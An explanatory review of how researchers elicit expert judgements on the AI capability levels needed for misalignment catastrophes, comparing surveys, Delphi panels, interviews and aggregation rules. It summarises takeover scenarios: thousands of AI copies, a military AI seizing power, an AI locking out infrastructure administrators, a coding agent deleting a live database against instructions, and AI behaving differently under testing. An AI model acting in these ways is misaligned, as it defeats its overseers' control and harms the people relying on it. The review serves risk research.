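# Expert elicitation of the AI capability levels that misalignment catastrophes would require

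## What does it mean to ask experts how capable a dangerous AI must be?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting knowledgeable people to state their judgements, usually as numbers with a range of uncertainty. Conservation biologists, engineers and political forecasters use it when a decision is due and the data for it do not exist. Researchers who study AI risk face a similar lack of data. Some of them fear that an AI system pursuing goals its developers never intended could cause a catastrophe. Nobody has seen this happen, so nobody can measure how capable the system would have to be, and estimates rest largely on expert judgement.

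Laboratory tests have not yet made it unnecessary to ask experts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of existing tests, rated the plausibility of losing control of AI as weak on the evidence so far. It attributed this rating to the immaturity of the testing and explicitly did not conclude that the risk is low. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), expert opinion can offer guidance where research is thin, but it cannot replace the research.

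A capability level is a specified degree of ability, such as being able to do month-long research projects as well as a human expert. A capability threshold is the level at which experts judge that a catastrophe becomes feasible, or that its risk becomes too high. "Feasible" and "too high" are different standards, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

### Misalignment, takeover and loss of control

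The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an AI system misaligned when it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. A system can be misaligned without malice. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The worry is that a system with far more power to act could make the same kind of error. A misalignment scenario describes how such an error could end in catastrophe.

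AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against people's wishes. Loss of control is a broader term, which the 2026 safety report uses for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The report separates active loss, where the systems undermine control, from passive loss, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. Takeover is the extreme form of active loss. Loss of control can also happen without misalignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. An expert asked only about "loss of control" may have any of these scenarios in mind.

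The outcomes also differ enormously in size. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared them by reviewing 130 works. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to estimate in dollars. They classified each scenario by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

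Their mildest category, deviation, covers events that cause some harm but are easy to contain, such as a coding agent wiping a production database despite instructions not to change anything. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment. None of the 12 scenarios fell below that limit, and the group does not count deviation as loss of control proper. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios belong here, including one in which an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal while hospitals and ports slow drastically. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios are in this category, and all end in human extinction.

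The categories are useful, but the chart behind them shows less than it seems to. Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence, and entered the same figure on both axes. Their method therefore cannot identify events that are permanent but mild. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, as the interim report of 2024 pointed out. Stix and colleagues also left human disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain. That is a serious omission for anyone interested in takeover, since people could survive one and have no further say in anything. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), an irrecoverable loss of control could mean a lasting dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity rather than extinction.

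Forecasting studies usually use the term existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, though the exact wording varies. The wording matters because a capability threshold applies to a particular outcome. Blacking out a country presumably requires a much less capable AI than causing human extinction, so an expert could reasonably give very different thresholds for the two.

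### Could it, and would it?

The literature on AI distinguishes capability from propensity. Stix and colleagues define a system's capabilities as what it can do under ideal conditions, with enough resources and with testers drawing out its best performance, and its propensities as what it tends to do in real use. Locksmiths, for example, are capable of burgling most houses, but few have the propensity to do it. The 2026 safety report adds a third condition, the deployment environment, meaning that someone must have put the system where it has, or can get, the access and permissions to do harm. Loss of control requires all three.

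A capability threshold concerns only whether a system could cause a catastrophe. This makes it a poor predictor of catastrophe, since a system far above the threshold may never do anything wrong. Its main appeal is for ruling catastrophe out. If a system cannot take over, nobody needs to determine whether it would want to, which is much harder to test in a system that might behave differently when it detects a test.

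Experts do not agree on which combination of abilities, or what level of them, would make a misalignment catastrophe possible, according to the 2026 safety report. Stix and colleagues write that researchers disagree about which capabilities matter, which smaller abilities make up each one, and when any of them becomes dangerous. They also found no agreed way to account for a system that might stay below every threshold and still be dangerous because of how its abilities combine. They therefore set thresholds aside for now and recommended restricting what AI systems can access and what permissions they hold.

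### Direct, conditional and reverse questions

Researchers can put the matter to an expert in three ways, and the answers are not interchangeable.

The researcher can ask directly for the least capable system that could bring about the outcome. The answer describes a system, which is what a company writing a safety policy wants. But "could" doesn't specify a probability, so an imaginative expert will find some route to disaster for a modest system and name a low level. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed this tendency in the policies of companies, which seemed mostly to consider whether a capability might lead to large-scale harm and not how likely the harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, because other things may stop the harm.

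A conditional question supplies the level and takes a probability in return: how likely is catastrophe if AI reaches this point? The answer is a conditional forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, favour conditional questions for policy work, on the ground that a bare 20% chance of some event tells a decision-maker little about whether a given action would change it. (The report comes from the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of its text, and human researchers directed and checked it.)

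A conditional forecast mixes ability with everything else, however. For an AI at level L, it breaks down roughly like this:

P(takeover | L) = P(it could) × P(it would, if it could) × P(it gets the chance and nobody stops it, if it could and would)

Suppose one expert thinks an AI at some level has a 50% chance of being able to take over, a 10% chance of trying if able, and a 40% chance of succeeding if it tries. Another expert puts the chance that it is able at 10% and the chance that it tries at 50%, and agrees on the last 40%. Both experts forecast a 2% chance of takeover, but their estimates of whether the AI is capable enough differ by a factor of five. A researcher who wants to know how capable such an AI must be would miss this disagreement by asking only for the overall forecast.

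The condition itself can also be vague. "AI reaches this level" doesn't specify when it does so, who owns the system or what safeguards surround it, and someone who expects the level in two years is picturing a different world from someone who expects it in thirty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that risk thresholds be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. This standard would also suit the levels in a questionnaire.

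In a reverse question, the researcher starts from the expert's existing estimate and asks what finding would change it most. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's estimate of the risk, and they call the expected size of that change the value of information. One simple measure of it is the average size of the shift, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose an expert puts the chance of AI takeover at 2%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain test will show AI agents evading shutdown, which would raise her estimate to 11%. Otherwise it would fall to 1%. The expected shift is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 percentage points. A finding that would raise her estimate to 50%, but that she gives only a 1% chance, has an expected shift of about 1 point. Looking for the most alarming finding may therefore be less useful than looking for a milder but likelier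 one.

Reverse questions show which measurements an expert would treat as evidence that an AI has reached a dangerous capability threshold, though they don't establish where that threshold is. They also identify experts whose minds no measurement would change.

### One set of judgements, two thresholds

Turning a conditional forecast into a threshold also requires choosing a cutoff probability, which is easy to miss because no expert supplies it. In an invented example, a researcher asks one expert for the probability of AI takeover once AI can do research projects of a given length as well as a human specialist. The expert answers 0.1% for projects that take a day, 2% for a month and 20% for a year.

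Someone must then decide how much risk is tolerable. If the limit is 1%, the capability threshold is the month-long project, the lowest of these levels whose risk exceeds 1%. If the limit is 5%, the threshold is the year-long project. Two officials could therefore accept all of the expert's estimates and still write rules that take effect at very different capability levels, without either being wrong about AI.

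Koessler and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, call this limit a risk threshold, meaning how likely a harm of a given severity may be before the risk counts as unacceptable. They propose that companies first set the risk threshold, then map the pathways from an AI's abilities to the harm, and then look for the abilities at which the estimated risk passes the limit. Those abilities become the capability threshold, which companies would mainly act on because abilities are easier to test than risk. Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform the choice of capability threshold without dictating it, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set the risk threshold, which seems right, since knowing a lot about AI gives nobody special authority over how much danger everyone else should accept.

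Other industries have also had to choose a limit on risk, and theirs are much lower than 1%. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, or 0.01%. The invented expert's figure for day-long projects is 0.1%, ten times higher, and for a far worse outcome. The comparison is loose because her numbers don't cover a specific time period. A real study would have to specify one, since a 2% risk in the year after AI reaches a level is a far greater danger than a 2% risk over the following century.

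The levels are also far apart. Any limit from 0.1% to just under 2% gives the same threshold, the month-long project, although the expert's estimate presumably passes 1% somewhere between a day and a month. A company with a 1% limit that waited for the month-long level would then act too late by her estimate. If the researcher had asked her the direct question, she might have named the day-long level, since 0.1% is not zero.

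### How researchers collect the answers

The formats in use differ mainly in which human error they guard against.

A survey is the simplest way to ask experts. The researcher sends one set of questions to many people, and each answers once, alone. This guards against hearing only from a few prominent experts, and respondents can't influence each other's answers. But if someone misreads a question, the mistake goes uncorrected, and the researcher may never find out.

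In a structured interview, an interviewer takes each expert separately through the same questions in the same order, checks that they both understand the terms in the same way, and records the reasons behind each number. This also helps experts who are not used to expressing what they know as probabilities. Interviews take time, so samples are small, and an interviewer can unintentionally influence an answer.

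In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers, sometimes over several rounds. Anonymity is meant to prevent groupthink and deference to senior participants. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists the method among the techniques for assessing AI risks that have not yet materialised. A known weakness is that experts may move towards the middle of the group's answers without being persuaded by the reasons given.

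The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi procedure whose initials stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It grew out of work on Australian biosecurity, and researchers have since used it in political forecasting and in models of AI risk. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017), in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, set out the procedure:

1. The organisers recruit a varied group of about 10 to 20 people. Age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well, so variety is a safer bet than picking the most eminent.
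2. Each expert investigates alone and answers privately. For a probability, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. Taking the extremes before the best guess makes people consider how they might be wrong and stops them anchoring on a favourite number. The organisers hold back background data until after this round for the same reason.
3. The group sees everyone's answers under codenames and discusses them. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The aim is to clear up differences of meaning and share evidence. Consensus is not a goal.
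4. Each expert makes a new private estimate, and the organisers combine these by a mathematical rule, so that nobody has to negotiate a figure.

For quantities other than probabilities, experts also state how sure they are that their range contains the truth, which earlier experiments found reduces overconfidence. The organisers then stretch or shrink every range to a common confidence level, usually 80% or 90%. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, C the expert's confidence and S the common level, the new lower end is B − (B − L) × S/C, and the upper end is adjusted in the same way. This rule works poorly for the very wide ranges that AI questions tend to produce. For example, an expert might think an AI must manage projects of 60 working days before it could escape control, with a range of 10 to 250 days and 60% confidence. At 80%, the lower end would be minus 7 days, which the organisers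 would have to cut off at zero. Stretching the logarithms of the numbers instead gives a lower end of about 5.5 days.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate the discussion step with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef in the Great Barrier Reef. In the opening round, every expert but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, and the remaining expert's guess was high enough to raise the group's mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14.

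That result is encouraging, but nobody can obtain one like it for AI takeover, because the experts' answers can't be checked against a count. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that a protocol does not guarantee accuracy. When the true answer won't be known in time, they recommend testing the experts on related questions that have known answers. For AI, that could mean forecasting next year's test scores. Nobody knows whether skill at those forecasts carries over to judging an unprecedented catastrophe.

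### Combining answers that differ a thousandfold

Experts on AI catastrophe can disagree by orders of magnitude even after careful thought, whereas experts on starfish can disagree because one of them made a mistake. When careful experts disagree that much, the rule for combining their answers matters as much as the answers. In another invented example, five experts give probabilities of 0.001%, 0.01%, 2%, 4% and 40% for takeover once AI can do month-long research projects.

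The median is the middle answer. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the five answers divided by five. The geometric mean is the fifth root of their product, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. The last two columns compare each result with the 1% and 5% limits from the earlier example.

| Rule | Combined estimate | Over a 1% limit? | Over a 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | Yes | No |
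| Arithmetic mean | 9.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0.32% | No | No |

The highest estimate is nearly thirty times the lowest, and whether an AI that can do month-long projects has reached the threshold depends entirely on which rule is used.

Someone who thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right should use the arithmetic mean, since a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 40% already contributes 8 points. The mean then depends heavily on the most worried expert. If that expert moved from 40% to 80%, it would rise from 9.2% to 17.2%. The geometric mean suits cases where experts are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, but it is sensitive to the lowest answers. If the least worried expert said 0.0001% instead of 0.001%, a difference few people could put into words, the geometric mean would fall from 0.32% to 0.20%, and a single answer of exactly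 zero would make it zero. The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, but in a small group it depends heavily on the middle expert. If the expert who said 2% changed her answer to 0.05%, the median would fall from 2% to 0.05%.

The IDEA protocol normally combines experts' answers by taking the arithmetic mean of their low, best and high estimates separately. Hemming and colleagues chose the mean because it is quick and participants understand it, and they acknowledge large comparisons in which it did worse than combining full probability distributions. They advise against discarding extreme answers unless these are plainly wrong, such as a probability above 100%. They also advise publishing every expert's final estimate beside the combined one, so that readers who prefer a different rule can apply it.

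## Which capabilities do researchers name when asked about catastrophe?

The most useful study on this question would ask a panel of experts to pick, from a scale of capability levels, the lowest that makes each of a list of misalignment scenarios feasible. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers have asked experts which scenarios are most likely, how much harm AI might do in five years, what the first human-level AI will look like, and how governments should set thresholds. The largest surveys, such as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, ask machine-learning researchers for dates and probabilities. Respondents must have some idea of how capable the AI would be, but they state it only occasionally, in a comment or an argument over a definition.

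### Scenarios whose AI is "sufficiently capable"

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions in August 2020 to 135 researchers, most of them at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate separately how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, was the cause. A catastrophe counted as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently.

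Three of the five scenarios involve misalignment. In one, named after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The other two come from "What failure looks like", an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the more violent one, developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and these fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, leaving people extinct or powerless. In the gentler one, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The remaining two scenarios are a war that AI makes worse and deliberate misuse.

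The descriptions of the Superintelligence and influence-seeking scenarios both contain the words "sufficiently capable" but don't specify how capable, which a capability threshold has to do. Two respondents could both have given the influence-seeking scenario 30%, one picturing systems about as able as a good team of hackers and the other systems far beyond any human, and their answers would not show the difference. The gentler scenario has no such condition and requires only AI good enough for people to hand their decisions over to it, which is presumably a much lower threshold.

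Respondents disagreed widely, although the median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other". Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Answers lay on average 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the average distance would have been about 28 points. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as sure as they would be about a fair die).

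This disagreement affects any attempt to set a single capability threshold for "AI catastrophe". Suppose an expert thinks the gentler scenario becomes feasible with AI that can do week-long office projects, and the Superintelligence scenario only with AI far better than any human. She would give the week-long projects as her threshold. A colleague who shares both judgements but doesn't count the gentler outcome as a catastrophe would give the superhuman system. Their thresholds would differ widely even though they agree about what AI can do at each level. The median respondent put only 50% on the three misalignment scenarios combined, so a panel would also need instructions to leave war and misuse aside.

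A questionnaire built from the well-known scenarios would also miss some that researchers have in mind. "Other" received the highest median, and Clarke and colleagues report that most of the scenarios respondents described under it had no public write-up.

Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the Superintelligence scenario. Clarke and colleagues warn that these respondents may find its premises as plausible as before but now expect another scenario to happen first. Scenarios that need less capable AI can happen sooner, so the shift could partly reflect a belief that other catastrophes require less capability. It could equally reflect beliefs about motives or politics.

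The survey is also old, and Clarke and colleagues concede that its scenarios overlapped and its instructions were incomplete. One respondent recalled not knowing whether to count a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. Respondents were meant to count it, but the instructions didn't make that clear.

### Human-level AI and its critics

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, using a standard list of questions that changed slightly over time. He began by defining human-level AI as a system that can do roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human, and asked what the first one would look like. He separately asked for the most likely way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but not whether human-level AI would be enough to cause one. Most interviewees took "existential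 catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Several interviewees disliked the definition, and their objections are more informative about capability thresholds than their answers. Alex Turner pointed out that no human can do anything close to 100% of cognitive tasks, so the bar is far too high to be called human-level. David Krueger worried that the bar would move, because AI will change which tasks are economically valuable. Ryan Greenblatt preferred to ask about the first AI that greatly changes the safety situation, such as one that speeds up AI research and development 15 or 20 times. He also thought it plausible (around 40%) that the first systems to automate most human labour will seem much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others.

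If Greenblatt is right, a single scale from "below human" to "above human" can't show when AI becomes dangerous. An AI could speed up research enormously and still fail at some ordinary office jobs, so a developer who waited for roughly 100% would wait too long. Turner thought the opposite error was also possible. He expected the first AI to pose an existential risk to be the first highly agentic one, meaning one that pursues its own goals over long periods, and to arrive some time after human-level AI.

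When the interviewees turned to catastrophe, the abilities in their stories varied a great deal.

| Interviewee | What the AI would need | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | The abilities of one skilled person, and cheap copying | A thousand copies working constantly do great damage, and could conceivably take over |
| Nora Belrose | Military power, which a military AI would already have | A military AI takes over (she put the chance of any AI takeover at around 1%) |
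| Daniel Filan | The ability to run an economy, chip factories included, with very little human help | AIs run the world and leave people something like a wildlife reserve |
| Ajeya Cotra, David Krueger and Evan Hubinger | The ability to do AI research | AI progress speeds up sharply, and far stronger systems follow |
| Gillian Hadfield | No extra ability: the AI lacks the skill of learning and following society's rules | People stop trusting banks, courts and other institutions that use AI, and the economy collapses |

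Gleave sets the lowest bar for a takeover by an AI that starts with no weapons. He compared his thousand copies with the team, which he guessed had no more than 100 members, behind Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. He assumed that the copies could coordinate. But copies of one mind share its blind spots, and few individuals can keep a thousand workers on one plan, so his threshold also requires an ability to coordinate that he did not specify.

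Belrose's scenario barely depends on the AI's capabilities, because an army has already given it some power and it can skip the steps of acquiring it. The capability level that experts consider necessary for takeover should therefore fall as the AI's access grows. If a question doesn't specify that access, experts will answer with different situations in mind. This supports the limits on access that Stix and colleagues recommended.

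Cotra, Krueger and Hubinger named the ability to do AI research. An AI with this ability may not be able to take over itself, but it might help build a more dangerous one. Krueger found it highly plausible that less than a month would pass between very smart AIs disrupting the world without overturning the status quo and superhuman systems running amok. Cotra expected this transition to take between several months and a couple of years. Krueger thought a company that set its threshold at the ability to take over might have only weeks of warning, and would do better to act when AI can do AI research.

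Hadfield's story doesn't fit the idea of a capability threshold, because her AI causes harm through incompetence and would be safer if it were more capable in the respect she cares about.

Two interviewees rejected the misaligned takeover story outright, including Turner, who thought that an AI would take over only if a person told it to. At least seven accepted the story to some degree. The other eight may not have rejected it, because McLean counted only the views that people raised. He also warned that everyone he interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and that nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. That institute has long been among the most pessimistic about takeover, so the interviews probably missed some of the story's strongest defenders.

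### One or two weeks of engineering work

The closest thing to an answer to the direct question is an anonymous comment in a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The core team works at the MIT FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland. In three online rounds between September and November 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk would be by 2030, and invited them to explain their ratings.

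One panellist, explaining a rating for AI that pursues its own goals, extrapolated from studies of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The panellist wrote that by 2030 one could conservatively expect frontier models to reliably complete, without help, tasks that would take a human software engineer about 40 to 80 hours. People can test for this level of capability, which the panellist said would let misaligned agents commit catastrophic acts, such as sophisticated and sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

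The study's time limit fixed the year, and the panellist worked forward to what AI could do by then and judged it enough. The answer shows that one expert considers 40 to 80 hours sufficient, but it doesn't establish a threshold, because the same expert might also consider 20 hours sufficient. The word "reliably" also matters, since an AI that finishes a two-week job half the time is much less useful to an attacker than one that nearly always finishes. This was the opinion of one of 125 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk, and nobody asked the others for a number.

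Some panellists would probably have refused to name a capability level. One expected no single dangerous system within five years, but a growing number of narrow systems told to maximise profit or manage a power grid. Their many small misalignments would add up to real economic and social damage. Another panellist recalled a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database, at a cost of perhaps thousands of dollars, and imagined the same mistake in a government's airline passenger records. The agent's ability is the same in both cases, but people have given it access to a different database.

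### What "dangerous capabilities" covers

The Delphi ratings seem to be better evidence than stray comments because many people gave them under a common procedure. For each risk they claimed to know about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and again assuming that these bodies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

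"AI possessing dangerous capabilities" tied with two other risks for the highest average severity. The 120 experts who said they knew about this risk gave it, on average, a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 without new precautions and a 12% chance with them. For AI pursuing its own goals, the averages were about 17% and 9%.

Saeri and colleagues gave the experts a description of dangerous capabilities that lists deception, developing and acquiring weapons, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development, situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) and self-proliferation. The wording comes from a taxonomy that condensed 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. The experts didn't choose or rank these capabilities, or say how much of any of them would be dangerous. An expert worried only about engineered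 viruses and another worried only about AI that copies itself could therefore have given the same answer, such as 20%.

The 21.5% is also not an estimate of misalignment risk alone, because the description allows for harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. One panellist argued that the harm was already severe because AI-enhanced drones had added between 1,000 and 100,000 casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Saeri and colleagues put people using AI as a weapon in a separate category, "weapons and cyberattacks", though they accept that the two overlap. The category for misaligned AI overlaps as well, since its description includes systems that use dangerous capabilities to seek power. Adding the percentages together would therefore count some disasters twice.

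"Catastrophic" also has a much lower threshold here than in studies of existential catastrophe. It meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after testing the questionnaire on six experts, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a category, because "severe" still stops at $10 billion.

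The two thresholds for "catastrophic", $100 billion in damage or a million deaths, also don't match. They imply a value of $100,000 per life, while American government agencies use over $10 million when they assess regulations. On that valuation, the financial threshold is about a hundred times lower than the death threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had quite different routes to catastrophe in mind. A cyberattack that shuts down payment systems for a few days might pass the financial threshold and kill hardly anyone, and the AI behind it could be far less capable than one able to defeat humanity.

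This probably explains a good part of the panel's pessimism. Even with precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and they gave environmental harm from AI 12%, the same as dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues compare their figures with those from forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. The frameworks cited for this in the full study come from American agencies responsible for dams, where the main worry is people drowning, and those agencies might not judge a $100 billion loss the same way.

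Some panellists revised their ratings between rounds. One expert reported changing the scores for competition between AI developers after other people argued in their comments that severe harms can begin when companies cut corners on safety. Other panellists wrote that they stood by their earlier answers.

Two features of the procedure make the movement hard to interpret. To save time, Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's previous answers in advance, so a panellist who clicked through would look the same as one who had reconsidered and kept their answers. In the final round, the feedback on misaligned AI opened with a summary written by a language model, which gave the 40-to-80-hour forecast a prominent place. Summaries of comments in a Delphi study influence which arguments the panel answers, and at least one panellist argued directly with a line in this one.

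The experts differed sharply on how much probability to give to catastrophe, and misalignment and dangerous capabilities were among the subjects that divided them most. Typical expected severity clustered around the middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues set a formal test of consensus for questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but not for severity, which experts answered with a spread of probabilities. The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the 21.5% measures uncertainty about the panel's average and is far narrower than the range of opinion within the panel.

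### Agreement on how to set a threshold

In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts, mostly from a network run by the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), to take part in their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The 166 who took part rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). None of the statements asked them to judge whether a specific level of ability was dangerous, so the survey does not show whether experts agree on where a capability threshold should go.

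Schuett and colleagues defined a capability threshold by a model's abilities and the safeguards that would be adequate for them. They reserved "red line" for abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. An expert could therefore accept a high capability threshold because they expect good safeguards, and that choice would be little evidence of when a misalignment scenario becomes feasible.

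The experts agreed most strongly about procedure. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds (mean 1.56) and believed conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also wanted separate thresholds for different capabilities (1.06), which is a reason not to look for one level of general ability at which AI becomes dangerous.

The panel agreed that capability thresholds should rest on threat models, meaning accounts of how an ability leads to harm (1.05). They agreed about as strongly that the lack of accepted threat models makes thresholds hard to set (1.06). Asking experts to name the abilities that each scenario requires would be a reasonable way to start developing these threat models.

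Participants gave weaker support to Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to derive capability thresholds from risk limits (mean 0.54). Those from the private sector were neutral (−0.08), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.70). Nearly a third of answers were neutral on whether thresholds should be numerical at all. The experts surveyed only mildly supported basing risk limits on expert opinion (0.63), slightly more than borrowing limits from other dangerous industries (0.61) or weighing costs against benefits (0.59).

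The statement that capability thresholds should determine whether a company pauses development drew a mean of 0.50 and more disagreement than all but one other statement. The mean rose to 0.83 for pausing when a company has passed a capability threshold and can't provide adequate safeguards, and to 1.27 for pausing when it has crossed a red line. People find it fairly easy to agree on what should follow once a line exists and a system has crossed it. Deciding where to draw the line is harder, and the survey didn't attempt it.

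Specific abilities did come up in a public consultation that ran alongside the survey, where 45 people answered open questions. Eleven wanted thresholds based on how autonomous an AI is. Their examples included an AI replicating itself without help and manipulating people as well as an expert could. Three treated self-replication as a red line. Five preferred economic measures, such as the value AI adds by automating research and development.

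Schuett and colleagues also reproduce five red lines that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They cover AI systems replicating or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks, and deceiving developers or regulators about any of these. The red line on seeking power forbids actions, so it concerns propensity more than capability. The others are closer to capability thresholds, but they are imprecise. For example, "replicating" covers both an AI that can copy its own files to an unguarded server and one that can keep copies running while a company and several governments hunt for them, though only the second sounds like the beginning of a takeover.

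Self-replication, cyberattacks, deception and AI research recur in these studies, but the groups of experts read each other's work, so their answers are not independent. The Delphi panel rated a list assembled from earlier lists. When participants in the consultation were asked which publications they had found useful, they most often named the paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues. The repetition is therefore good evidence of which abilities people in the field discuss, but weaker evidence that a catastrophe would require them.

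### Agreement that AI was not there yet

The clearest consensus appears in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which described broad agreement that AI at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. But the 2026 edition reports disagreement about where the threshold lies.

The two statements are compatible. Someone who thinks the threshold is two weeks of reliable engineering work and someone who thinks it is far beyond human ability could both have joined the consensus of 2025, since AI was below both levels. Their agreement showed that they put the threshold above the level AI had reached, without showing how far above. As AI improves, people should leave such a consensus one at a time, starting with those whose thresholds are lowest. An observer may not be able to tell whether a dissenter has seen AI reach a level she had long considered dangerous or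 has lowered her threshold after a frightening news story, unless a panel recorded its members' thresholds beforehand.

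## Which capability findings would change forecasters' estimates of catastrophe?

Forecasters can put their thresholds on record by naming in advance the findings that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run two studies in which participants looked for future events that would raise or lower their estimates of the risk. Some of those events are demonstrations of a capability, though neither study asked how capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe.

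### Eleven concerned forecasters and eleven skeptics

Most of the evidence comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to settle in advance what evidence should change each side's views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2023. The 11 "skeptics" had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier FRI tournament, and had given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters, generalists with a top record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved the experts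 in this group.

FRI picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them is no guide to the spread of opinion among experts at large.

Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". In such a collapse, world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years starting before 2100. AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believe the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022, so deliberate misuse counts. An AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive but powerless does not count as an existential catastrophe. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to such takeovers.

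Over eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Together with FRI they produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each.

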